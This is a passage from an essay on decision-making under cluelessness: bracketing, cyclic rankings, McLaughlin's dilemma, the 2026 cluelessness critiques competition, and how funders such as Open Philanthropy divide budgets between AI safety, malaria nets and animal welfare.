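| A | Tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | Heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
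| B | Tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ben does better under plan A if the coin lands heads and under plan B if it lands tails, so we are clueless about which plan is better for him. The same is true of Cara. Under bottom-up bracketing only Ann counts, so it recommends A, which is better for her. But B produces more good in total however the coin lands, so this recommendation violates statewise dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that is better whatever happens. Top-down bracketing favours B, because we aren't clueless about the three people taken together. Kollin and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

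### Rankings that go in circles

Top-down bracketing has a problem of its own, which it shares with the bottom-up version. Here are three plans that affect only Ann and Ben, again with a coin of unknown bias:

| Plan | Ann | Ben if heads | Ben if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, we are clueless about which is better for Ben, and Ann does better under A. Between B and C, we are again clueless about Ben, and Ann does better under B. But Ben does better under C than under A whether the coin lands heads or tails, and he gains more than Ann loses. So A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

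Some philosophers think that "better than" can't form a cycle because of what it means. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose without being a theory of which outcome is better. Someone choosing among all three plans still needs a rule. Kollin and colleagues suggest ruling out a plan only if a second plan ranks above it and above every plan the first ranks above. This rules out none of the three plans, so all are permissible.

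They give most attention to the danger that someone could exploit a person with circular rankings, much like the person who paid the devil for trades that led back to the original ticket. Suppose the director holds plan A, and ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. She can pay a small fee now to keep A for good. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, she can swap A for C. Looking ahead, she sees that she would accept C at the last step, so she would take B at the step before. She ranks keeping A above B even after subtracting the fee, so she pays for something she already has.

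To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first exclude any course of action that has lower ordinary expected value than another under every reasonable set of probabilities. Paying the fee is worse in this sense than refusing both earlier offers and taking C, so she can't pay it. Keeping A to the end is also worse than taking C. That leaves B and C, and bracketing favours B. She avoids the fee but ends up with a plan that ranks below the one she started with.

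The authors aren't confident that this is the best way to handle a series of choices. In particular, it might undervalue information that would make the decision-maker less clueless later. That is a serious gap for a director deciding whether to fund research on cosmic arguments before acting on them.

### Deciding what counts as a beneficiary

Bracketing also requires a list of separate beneficiaries. People are the obvious choice, but small changes in timing affect who is born, so buying nets and granting the wish would lead to different future people. For each option, the happy people who would exist only if the donor chose it form a group that favours it. The largest groups she can form will then disagree, so she will get no recommendation.

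Counting regions of space and time works better. A region of Earth a thousand years from now may contain happy people whichever charity she chooses, so she is clueless about it as a whole and can leave it out. But a region has no interests, and it is odd for a moral theory to treat it as if it did. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, considers this a serious worry but is open to regions still being the best we can do.

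Near-term projects can run into conflicts too. Persuading people to eat less meat spares farm animals, but it may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives might contain more suffering than happiness. If we can judge the effect on each group but not on both together, we can build one large group for which the effects count in favour of the project and another for which they count against it. So a director who turns to near-term causes for clear answers might not always get them.

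### What would remain of the case for AI safety

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to improve the far future. We are usually more clueless about distant effects, so we should leave those out.

Longtermists reply that some events, such as human extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, could permanently settle the course of the future, and that we may know which of these are good. Kollin and colleagues answer that we also need to know how to make the good events more likely. Research on dangerous pathogens might prevent a pandemic or help someone start one, and public warnings about a catastrophic risk might give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

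Greaves and MacAskill considered this kind of objection. They doubted that any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. At that rate, the director's $10 million would save 100 lives. Kollin and colleagues think this confidence is unjustified. The two groups disagree about AI itself, so they would still disagree even if there were nobody else in the universe.

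A director who adopts bracketing to exclude distant aliens from her decisions may also lose much of her case for protecting the long-term future. Clifton recognizes this difficulty and thinks longtermists who leave out acausal effects need to explain why they don't also leave out ordinary long-term effects.

They might answer that we have some evidence about how AI systems fail and how governments respond to danger, but hardly any about what distant agents want. Whether this difference is large enough depends on how wide the director's ranges are. Suppose she again compares nets that would save 1,000 lives with an AI safety grant that would lower the chance of AI killing everyone by at least one in a million, and so save, in expectation, at least 8,000 people now alive.

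| What the director is clueless about | Whom she still counts | What she should fund |
|---|---|---|
| Only distant parts of the cosmos | Everyone on Earth, now and later | AI safety |
| Earth's long-term future as well | People alive now | AI safety, by at least 8,000 lives to 1,000 |
| Also whether the grant raises or lowers AI risk this century | People who would receive nets | Malaria nets |

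The grant would have to reduce the risk by only one in eight million to match the nets in the middle row, but it must do so on every probability estimate she considers reasonable. Safety research could also help companies build powerful AI sooner. If one reasonable estimate implies that the grant raises the risk by one in ten million, she can no longer rank the options for people alive now, and she should buy the nets.

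DiGiovanni doubts that we know of any specific project that lowers AI risk in expectation. He also suspects that, if only near-term effects counted, the best animal welfare projects would be better value than AI risk projects. His scepticism is easier to accept for plans to shape what a superintelligence does in a billion years than for tests that catch dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model. A director who adopted bracketing would therefore have reason to favour AI work whose results she could check within a few years. Tomasik's simulation argument supports the same preference, for quite different reasons.

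Bracketing also handles some cosmic arguments more easily than others. Acausal arguments concern regions far beyond our reach, so a decision-maker can leave those regions out and still count nearer consequences. Arguments about alien civilizations concern the same galaxies that our descendants might settle. If she leaves those galaxies out because she can't tell whether aliens would use them well, she also leaves out most of the future that longtermists want to protect.

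A decision-maker who ignores distant places can't ignore a simulation on the same grounds, because if we are in one, it contains everything around us. The simulation argument matters here mainly because our future may be short if we are simulated, which is a reason to focus on near-term effects. If she already counts only those effects, the argument changes little.

### Setting aside whole moral views

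DiGiovanni has since applied the same method to moral views. He defines a view as a moral theory together with rules for forming beliefs and making decisions. He was responding to the awkward result that an impartial person who is clueless about everything can't say that kicking a puppy is wrong. The kick might upset an onlooker who works in AI safety and make her work harder, or it might make her work less hard.

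Ordinary morality forbids kicking the puppy, but averaging it with the impartial view doesn't help. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to an impartial view on which the kick is worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, and 10% to ordinary morality, on which it is worth −10. The average is then anything from −901 to +899, so she still can't tell whether the kick is good or bad overall. DiGiovanni's solution is to look for the largest sets of views that can rank the options together. Here that excludes the impartial view and leaves ordinary morality, so she should not kick the puppy.

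It isn't always clear how to divide up the views. In an example by Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw in a product and can either tell the press or report it inside the company. If she counts virtue ethics as one view and a slightly partial form of consequentialism as another, both options are permissible. If she splits each into two narrower views, she gets a different answer, though her beliefs haven't changed.

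A longtermist could also argue that if we give even a little weight to a view on which probabilities are exact and the future is astronomically large, its stakes may outweigh everything else, just as the stakes of evidential decision theory did in the wager. DiGiovanni concedes that this argument isn't obviously unreasonable, but he resists it because he thinks the reasons for adopting exact probabilities are weak and that numbers produced that way shouldn't count as high stakes.

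His own practical conclusion is mixed. He thinks this method at least permits someone choosing a career to work on near-term causes, because a career in a long-term cause would mean giving up a great deal of near-term good. But if a friend on the safety team at an AI company urgently needed advice, he would follow the long-term views and give it, since they favor helping, doing so takes little away from anyone, and the near-term views give no strong reason against it.

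### The 2026 competition

The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, invited critiques of the unawareness argument during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. According to *Results* (Aldred 2026), the competition drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, reported that their minds had not changed significantly, so they didn't award a special prize of up to $50,000. All three had already argued for cluelessness, so their verdict is weaker evidence than a neutral panel's would be, but their specific objections to the winning essays still deserve an answer.

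Elliott Thornley won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). He argued that an impartial person can sometimes rule out an act even when she can't rank it against any single alternative. For instance, a risky grant might save 100 people if some unknown claim is true, and another might save 100 people if the claim is false. A safe grant saves 40 either way. If the probability p of the claim could be anything from 0 to 100%, the director can't rank any two of these grants. But she could toss a fair coin to choose between the risky ones, and the expected number of people saved would be

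½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

for every value of p. The coin toss is better than the safe grant on every probability, so she shouldn't choose the safe grant.

An act that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable probability can't be worse than a coin toss in this way. Thornley therefore recommends choosing such an act. In practice, he would take the one that looks best when he forces himself to name exact probabilities, which is close to ordinary expected value reasoning.

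The rule is hard to apply. Thornley proposed comparing an act with slight variations of it. He found it hard to believe that reflection could show a gift of exactly $5.00 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so he concluded that $5.00 is never the best amount. A commenter pointed out that $5.00 might tie with those amounts, and Thornley agreed that the test doesn't seem to work.

Another of Clifton's doubts is that once the coin has landed, the director is left with one risky grant and again can't say it is better than the safe one. He also thinks that being best on a single probability estimate is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable estimate and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. This is a good reason not to let the rule override other moral considerations. The rule also wouldn't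 exclude cosmic projects, since any of them might be best on somebody's reasonable probabilities.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) criticizes the maximality rule. Take one project with an expected benefit between −1 and 99, and another with an expected benefit between −50 and 50. Under maximality, neither is better than doing nothing, and the two are treated alike. Vinding would instead let justification come in degrees. One measure he considers divides the midpoint of the range by half its width, which gives 49/50 = 0.98 for the first project and 0 for the second.

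This is attractive because it seems wrong that a single outlying probability can cancel a strong case. But the result depends heavily on where a range ends. In the example of nets and wishes, the nets' value ranges from −60 to 15, with a midpoint of −22.5. The wish has a value of 6, so comparing midpoints favours the wish. DiGiovanni objects that in real cases the ends of the range are so vague that we can't tell which option the midpoints favour.

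The judges also object that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding thinks this may be defensible, but it would mean that the director's choice could depend on distant galaxies that neither grant affects. Putting a limit on value had the same problem.

The other essay that shared second prize defended bottom-up bracketing. It argued that moral reasons come from individual people, so if Ann is the only person with a clear complaint, a larger total shouldn't override that complaint. The judges found the essay rigorous but doubted that bottom-up bracketing would give much guidance once we count all the future people a donation might help or harm.

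Vinding thinks a graded approach would support building capacity, by doing research and keeping resources flexible until we know more. Bostrom and Carlsmith gave similar advice about cosmic questions. DiGiovanni replies that any real attempt to build capacity will have large side effects, which could be good or bad. In an earlier forum discussion, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a contributor asked why we should assume that later decision-makers would use the extra resources well. Postponing a decision therefore does not escape cluelessness if the total consequences of waiting are just as hard to judge.

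Waiting is also a poor way to learn. *The Learning Trap* (2026), a competition entry that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote in full, compares simulated agents choosing among ten projects of unknown value. An agent that did nothing whenever it couldn't rank the options never acted in 300 runs, so it never learned which projects worked. Another agent with the same beliefs picked freely among the options it couldn't rule out and did about as well as one with exact probabilities. DiGiovanni pointed out that he had never recommended doing nothing by default.

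In another model, entering an unfamiliar field either doubles the benefit in every later period or causes a one-time loss equal to fifty periods of ordinary benefit. If reasonable estimates of the chance of success go as low as 15%, entering is better on all of them only when more than 289 periods remain. DiGiovanni replied that we don't know how much time we have, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse a conclusion.

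The entry also includes a test without any feedback, in which the best guesses did no better than a coin toss. The director can learn from malaria programmes and, to some extent, from experiments on AI systems, but she will never find out whether a grant pleased a distant civilization.

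## Whether there is a principled place to stop

Nobody can say exactly when a probability becomes small enough to ignore, or how wide a range of estimates must be before the director can no longer compare two grants. If she funds AI safety for the sake of 10^38 future lives but won't change any grant because of arguments about simulations or distant agents, a critic can accuse her of stopping at the point where she felt uncomfortable.

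Longtermists hear the same complaint from outsiders. Stephen Bush, a *Financial Times* journalist, reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and noticed that its arguments seemed to imply he was wrong to stay childless and spend the money on himself and his partner instead. MacAskill denies claiming this, but Bush thought the reasoning led there anyway. McLaughlin (2022), in *The train to crazy town*, suspects the problem is general. He argues that once you accept a little utilitarian reasoning, you may have no consistent way to refuse the rest, and so no principled place to get off Cotra's train.

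### McLaughlin's dilemma

The argument adapts one that the economist Tyler Cowen published in 1996. It applies to any moral theory that meets three conditions:

1. It can compare any two options, which philosophers call having universal domain.
2. It counts utility, meaning people's wellbeing or the satisfaction of their preferences, among the things that make an option better.
3. It never treats additional utility as practically worthless, however much there already is.

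Most effective altruists also want other things to matter, such as rights or loyalty to one's family. They want some losses of this kind to be so bad that no gain in utility could make up for them. McLaughlin argues that this is incompatible with the three conditions.

Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except utility, and we keep adding utility to B. If B eventually becomes better, enough utility can outweigh everything else. If A always stays better, the value of each addition must be shrinking towards zero, which violates the third condition.

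His main illustration compares a small, blissful population with a world that contains only terrible suffering. We then add people to the second world whose lives last one minute and are barely worth living. Either some number of these people would make up for the suffering, or additional good lives eventually add almost no value.

Cowen thinks anyone can invent new cases like this by adding up enough tiny amounts of pleasure, pain or probability. In a related case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the good in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each press raises the expected value by 2%, so someone who maximizes expected value keeps pressing. After ten presses, the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that any good is left is about 1 in 840.

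MacAskill answered Cowen by suggesting that we spread our confidence over several moral views. McLaughlin replies that a rule for combining them is itself a system for comparing every option, so the dilemma returns. The director faced this problem earlier, when a 1% doubt about whether value has a limit was enough to decide everything.

### Testing the conditions

The third condition asks for more than most people need. Suppose the director values saving n lives at

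n / (1 + n/L),

where L is a trillion. Saving all eight billion people alive today then counts as saving 7.94 billion, so numbers still matter in any disaster on Earth. But saving 10^38 lives counts as saving just under a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of securing that future is therefore worth 1,000 lives, the same as her short-term option in the simulation example.

This keeps utility from outweighing everything else, but she has to choose L. The long-term grant wins by ten to one if she sets L at ten trillion, and the short-term grant wins by the same margin if she sets it at a hundred billion. She could not learn from ordinary moral experience which value is right, so the charge of arbitrariness has some force.

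McLaughlin's two possibilities also omit a theory that ranks options first by how well they respect rights and uses utility only to break ties. Each unit of utility would then count as much as the last, but no amount would outweigh a right. Cowen's proof relies on properties of the real numbers, and no single scale of real numbers can represent such a ranking. Few people would want this theory, though, because exact ties are rare and the slightest risk to someone's rights would outweigh saving a million lives.

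One commenter on McLaughlin's essay suggested limiting which benefits we add together. On this view, no number of cured headaches outweighs a death, although many deaths outweigh one. The commenter accepted that this might require arbitrary thresholds or rankings that go in circles. The limit also does little to block cosmic arguments, because the lives Bostrom counted would be full lives, which the view still allows us to add together.

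McLaughlin would give up the first condition. He is more than 60% confident that some values can't be compared systematically, and that we therefore have to judge some conflicts case by case. Cowen made a similar suggestion to MacAskill, calling utilitarianism a "mid-scale theory" that works for rent control and tariffs but not for how to live or what to do about all of nature. MacAskill thought we should be more ambitious, and has written that specially trained AI systems might one day find ethics easy. McLaughlin answers that even the smartest AI couldn't remove a logical contradiction, and could at most advise us which unwelcome conclusion to accept.

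He also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that it can be principled to insist on drawing a line even if there may be no principled place to draw it. This seems right. Nobody can show that a speed limit should be 30 rather than 31, but that isn't a reason to have no limit.

But if the director's values can't rank two options, she can either refuse or accept the strange one without making a mistake, so she still has to use her judgment. Another commenter listed the choices as using no principles, following them all the way, or following them until the results get too crazy. McLaughlin replied that the last choice comes in many versions and that no higher principle selects among them. Someone else asked why principles have to cover every situation. That is a good question for a foundation, because it only has to choose among the grants it is considering.

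### What the next step assumes

McLaughlin says that the further challenges to utilitarianism seem to need no new premises, because they all come from weighing everyone's experiences and preferences impartially. That may be true of many moral puzzles, but most cosmic arguments do need something new:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Simulations greatly reduce the value of long-term work | SIA, choosing for all your copies, or near-certainty that we are simulated |
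| Aliens would replace most of what we would achieve | SIA or choosing for all your copies, and aliens who do about as much good as we would |
| We should serve the values of distant agents | Evidential decision theory or something like it, and agents with other values who decide as we do |
| Any chance of an infinite good is better than every finite good | Only that infinite goods are possible and that even the smallest chances count |

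Someone who accepts astronomical stakes can still reject SIA, follow causal decision theory and think of herself as one person instead of a trillion copies. She has an argument for each position, so her stopping place isn't arbitrary. A critic might appeal to the wager for evidential decision theory, but she can reject its assumption that large stakes make up for low confidence in a method of reasoning.

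The charge is hardest to answer for the last row. A person who lets a tiny chance of 10^38 lives outweigh a certain good has already accepted nearly everything that the argument for infinite goods requires. Someone who funds AI safety because the risk is fairly high has much less to explain.

### Refusing without finding the mistake

In *Book Review* (2022), an essay on MacAskill's book, Scott Alexander considers an argument that starts with five billion people who are as happy as anyone can be, at level 100. Adding five billion people at level 80, who take nothing from the others, seems to improve the world. Bringing everyone to 95 seems to improve it again, since the average had been 90. More steps of the same kind lead to a trillion people at 0.01, who barely prefer being alive.

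Alexander has a rough theory that would block the argument, but he isn't committed to it. If every theory led to something terrible, he would refuse to extend any of them that far. He would decline the first switch away from World A, even though it looks like an improvement. He admits that this is "anti-intellectual".

It is more reasonable than he makes it sound. He imagines a series of 28 switches, each of which seems obviously good. If you are 98% sure about each switch and your possible mistakes are independent, the chance that you are right about all of them is 0.98^28, or 57%. You may well be more than 57% sure that the final world is worse than the first. In that case you should conclude that one of the steps is wrong, even if you can't say which.

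The same defence is weaker for the director, because Alexander's argument leads to a world he is sure he doesn't want. Most of the cosmic arguments lead instead to claims about what the universe contains or how decisions are correlated, and the oddness of such claims is poor evidence against them, since physics is full of odd facts. The actions they support are often ordinary too, such as buying more malaria nets or favouring alignment over biosecurity.

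She can also reject the whole series of arguments and still fund AI safety. Alexander points out that AI might kill people who are alive now, so worrying about it doesn't require a theory about our descendants in the year 30,000.

### Becoming less sure of the previous stop

The further stops made Cotra less committed to the astronomical waste argument and more sympathetic to people who had got off before it. In the remarks Carlsmith quotes, she adds that she became more willing to listen to her own doubts about the argument.

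This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since she applied the same standard to her colleagues' discomfort as to her own. Probability theory gives it some support. If a way of reasoning implies a strange conclusion, the reasoning can't be more likely to be right than the conclusion. Someone who is 80% confident in the reasoning but at most 30% confident in the conclusion has to change one of those numbers.

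How much confidence she should lose in the reasoning depends on what else the conclusion needs. If it also needs an independent premise that she considers only 25% likely, the probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, so she can stay 80% confident in the reasoning while doubting the conclusion. Her discomfort with acausal arguments should therefore lower her confidence mainly in their decision theory, and only slightly in the astronomical waste argument. Discomfort with infinite goods should mainly lower her confidence in unrestricted expected-value reasoning, because the argument for them needs little else.

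### No single line

Carlsmith denies that anyone has to pick a stop. He argues that the line has no clear beginning, because common sense is already full of philosophical assumptions, and what seems obvious to you and your friends would have seemed radical in many other times and places. It also has no clear end, because the theories break down in infinite cases. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he added that the arguments don't form a single line, since a person can reject longtermism and still face many of the same problems. He prefers a colleague's comparison to a wilderness, where many paths lead in different directions and you might get lost.

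He therefore sets a higher bar for acting on an argument than for being interested in it. When he had only heard about the simulation argument, he found it interesting but expected a closer look to reveal some problem. After writing a long paper on it, he thought he would have found any obvious hole, but he still didn't know what people should do about it.

Some physical theories imply that random fluctuations produce brief observers called Boltzmann brains, perhaps so many that most observers like us are among them. This is the one conclusion Carlsmith flatly refuses. He accepts that the argument for it is structurally similar to the simulation argument, but says "I'm not a Boltzmann brain" without giving a reason. He could argue that a Boltzmann brain's apparent knowledge of physics would be an accident, so anyone who accepted the conclusion would lose their grounds for believing the physics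 behind it. His version of the simulation argument is less open to this reply because it doesn't rely on estimates of computing power.

Having several attitudes available toward an argument makes it easier to be honest about uncertainty, but it could also let a director avoid acting on inconvenient arguments by calling them all "interesting". If she says beforehand what would persuade her to act, other people can at least check whether she applies the same standard each time.

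### If each argument has overturned the last

The first steps of Bostrom's nanotechnology example reversed its conclusion three times, so it is natural to expect a fourth reversal. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of extrapolating from a short record, puts the chance that the next argument reverses the conclusion at

(reversals so far + 1) / (arguments so far + 2) = 4/5.

If she knew that exactly one argument remained, she should change sides immediately. But she doesn't know how many remain. If m arguments are still to come, and each independently has a chance r of reversing the conclusion, the chance that her present conclusion matches the final one is

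½ × (1 + (1 − 2r)^m).

| Arguments still to come (m) | Chance she is right if r is 80% | Chance she is right if r is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |

The last column uses a different record, because people remember the arguments that overturned something and forget those that didn't. Simulations, acausal cooperation and aliens all weakened or redirected the case for long-term work, but none reversed it on the estimates by Tomasik, Finnveden and Riché. If we count only those three arguments, there have been no reversals, and Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next argument will be one. We have no way to tell which record is the right one to use.

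With either record, a long series of future arguments leaves her close to 50%. The argument from succession is therefore a reason to be less confident in the present conclusion, but not to follow whichever argument came last.

The model supports study only in some cases. If two or three arguments remain, research might find them all and settle the question. If ten remain, finding one leaves nine, and the director would still be about as likely to be wrong as right. Carlsmith thinks more information would be valuable because we understand so little, but he would have only a few people work on these questions now. The model is also simpler than real decisions, in which a new argument may halve a project's value without making it harmful. Still, it suggests that a director who expects many more reversals should look for grants that would be worth making whichever answer is right.

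### The record of strange arguments

Worry about AI takeover once seemed strange too. Carlsmith cites a 2015 article in which the journalist Dylan Matthews accused longtermists concerned with existential risk of falling for a Pascal's mugging. Today legislators and AI companies openly discuss the danger. The worry is still unproven, since no AI has taken over, but events have tested the part of the case about how quickly AI would improve.

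*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. So did Todd, although critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating company hype. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

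Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the boldest public claims. By August it had settled five, four of them as misses, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is small, and a forecast can miss its date while being right about the direction, but anyone who had believed every bold claim would also have made serious mistakes.

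Moral arguments have sometimes gone from strange to obvious too. *Book Review* retells MacAskill's example of Benjamin Lay, a Quaker born in 1682 who lived in a cave and was, as far as anyone can tell, the first abolitionist. He persuaded some fellow Quakers, who persuaded others, and a view that had hardly any supporters before 1700 eventually won almost everywhere. But we count this as a success because we agree with Lay. It is harder to list the moral movements that failed, or to say which of them deserved to fail.

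Examples like these show that some correct ideas once seemed ridiculous, but the director needs to know what share of ridiculous-seeming ideas turn out to be correct. If people laughed at a hundred arguments and five were right, knowing that people laughed doesn't help identify those five.

Failures are easy to find. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844, and some of them left their crops in the fields. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he favoured ending food aid to countries he considered beyond help. Famines killed far fewer people than he expected. Alexander described his own failures, which Carlsmith discussed with Wiblin and colleagues. As a young man he found one conspiracy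 theory after another convincing, and then each rebuttal too. He concluded that his own conviction was weak evidence that an argument was right.

Sometimes study settles the matter. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it wouldn't and went on with their work. They could settle the question because they already understood most of the relevant physics. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of what aliens value or how to count copies of a person.

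Success with AI forecasts tells us little about cosmic arguments, mainly because a forecast about AI can have a date and a measurable result, while nobody will ever be able to check a claim that distant agents cooperate when we do. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasting report, published an essay in 2021 describing what 2026 would look like, and he evaluates it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

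Forecasting skill may not carry over even from one kind of question to another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. We don't yet know how well they do on less traditional ones, such as how the result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Claims about simulators are much further from anything forecasters have had practice with. The people who were right about AI progress deserve more trust about AI, but hardly any more about whether to accept SIA.

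Their success weakens one objection to cosmic arguments, that a conclusion this strange can't be true, but it doesn't make any particular cosmic argument much more likely to be right. Evidence about aliens would be more useful. If astronomers found a galaxy that another civilization had visibly rebuilt, the director would learn more about Riché's estimate than from any number of correct forecasts about AI.

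## What funders and strategists do

Large funders have to set budgets, and AI strategy researchers have to choose which questions to work on, before anyone settles these arguments. Their choices are some evidence of how much weight the arguments deserve. They mostly justify these choices by three rules: divide resources among rival views, act on conclusions that look good from several angles, and leave the strangest questions to people who will be better placed to answer them. How strong this evidence is depends on how good the reasons for these rules are.

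### Dividing a budget

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defended the first rule on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded. By a worldview he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs can be about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview you find plausible, instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value.

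He began with the case against it. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to persuade companies to go cage-free could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life (200 × 2 × 0.25). Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should therefore think the campaigns are 10,000 times as good as the malaria charity. If a hen's year is worth a hundredth as much, they are still 100 times as good, and if it is worth nothing, they do no good. Only someone whose valuation fell in a narrow range would find the two causes about equal. So one cause is probably far better than the other, and a funder who doesn't mind risk seems to have good reason to give everything to the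 one it thinks is more likely to be better.

Karnofsky's first answer relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that once a field like AI risk or animal welfare has tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose the director of our foundation has ten worldviews to choose from. A million dollars does one unit of good according to each of nine of them, and five units according to the tenth.

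| How she spends $10 million | Best worldview gets | Each of the others gets | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the best | $10 million | $0 | 10 |
| Equal shares | $1 million | $1 million | 14 |
| Shares that do the most good | $5.3 million | $0.53 million | 15.7 |

If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, as in the last row, the total good is highest when a worldview that is five times as good as another gets ten times as much money. This is because the last dollar given to each worldview then does the same amount of good.

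Concentrating does more good than equal shares when the gap between worldviews is much wider. If the best worldview is v times as good as each of the others, concentrating on it does 2v units of good and equal shares do v + 9, so concentrating is better whenever v is above nine. When v is 1,000, the split that does the most good gives each of the other nine worldviews about $500. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

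The claimed stakes of acausal cooperation are far more than nine times as large as those of ordinary work, and infinite stakes are larger still. If the director compares these stakes directly with those of her other options, she will give work on them either almost all of her budget or about enough to pay one researcher for a day, depending on how she discounts them. She needs some other argument to justify a moderate share.

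### Views with no common scale

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values who have to agree on how to use money before they know which of them will have it. Suppose one of ten people, chosen at random, will receive the director's $10 million. If the winner spends it all on her own favourite cause, she does two units of good by her own standards and none by anyone else's, so each person expects 0.2 units before the draw. If the winner divides the money equally among their causes, each person expects one unit. They would therefore all agree to divide it, even though the winner would then do half as much good by her own standards. This resembles the reasoning behind ECL, but here the other parties live on Earth and we can ask them what they want.

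In a 2018 post, Open Philanthropy added that some worldviews may have no common scale. Someone might give a 50% chance to the view that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance to the view that chickens don't matter. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and some astronomical number on the second. The average is astronomical too, so helping the 1,000 people is far better. Changing the unit reverses the ranking even though the probabilities are the same.

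The post also pointed out that a funder can't use expected value to fairly assess someone's distrust of expected value. A person might reject a conclusion because she doesn't trust calculations built on speculative numbers. If the funder gives her distrust a probability and enters it into another such calculation, the speculative numbers will usually still determine the result.

These are good reasons not to let the largest number decide everything, but they don't determine what share each worldview should get. Open Philanthropy considered a case where you have 80% confidence in one worldview and 20% in another, but the second would offer opportunities 1,000 times as good if true. The second then has 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units of expected value for every 0.8 from the first, a ratio of 250 to one. Dividing the money by confidence alone would give the second a fifth. Open Philanthropy expected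 to end up somewhere in between but had no formula for where, so people can call its split arbitrary too.

Another principle in the post could justify spending based on an argument that has no dedicated budget. The principle is that a funder should take an opportunity that is unusually good under one plausible worldview if it requires only an ordinary sacrifice under another. In the post's example, a funder values a year of chicken life at 0.5% of a human year, and so prefers hen campaigns to its usual human charities by 2,500 to one. It then finds a $1 million treatment for a rare disease that would save two million years of human life. On the funder's common scale, the treatment is less than half as good as the campaigns but 1,000 times as good as the usual human charities, and Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it. A project to benefit distant civilizations could also qualify,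 if anyone could identify one that was clearly that good.

### Where the money has gone

The 2018 post said that work to improve the long-term future would probably get at least half of all available capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which helps people in ways a funder can justify with fairly simple reasoning and no exotic or speculative claims. Karnofsky thought that without this giving, he and the rest of the organization's board would worry more about fooling themselves, because so much of their other work was ambitious. He thought the other members would probably agree. He considered less than 1% clearly too little for this purpose and more than 50% clearly too much.

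The post also suggested a moderate near-term view that counts benefits to future people, but only up to 10 to 100 times the number now alive. With eight billion people alive, that limit is 80 billion to 800 billion lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of securing the whole future would then be worth 80 to 800 lives, so the director would do better to save 1,000 people with malaria nets. A funder could adopt this limit without any opinion about simulations and still avoid most of the conclusions that seem to follow from counting very large numbers of lives.

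Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it posted in September 2026, reports 2025 commitments of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and $65 million for biosecurity. Together these are about two fifths of a total just above $1 billion. This doesn't show that the funder fell short of the 2018 plan, because the sum may leave out other long-term grants and the plan concerned the whole stock of capital. In 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, and by September it had already given more than $150 million to biosecurity.

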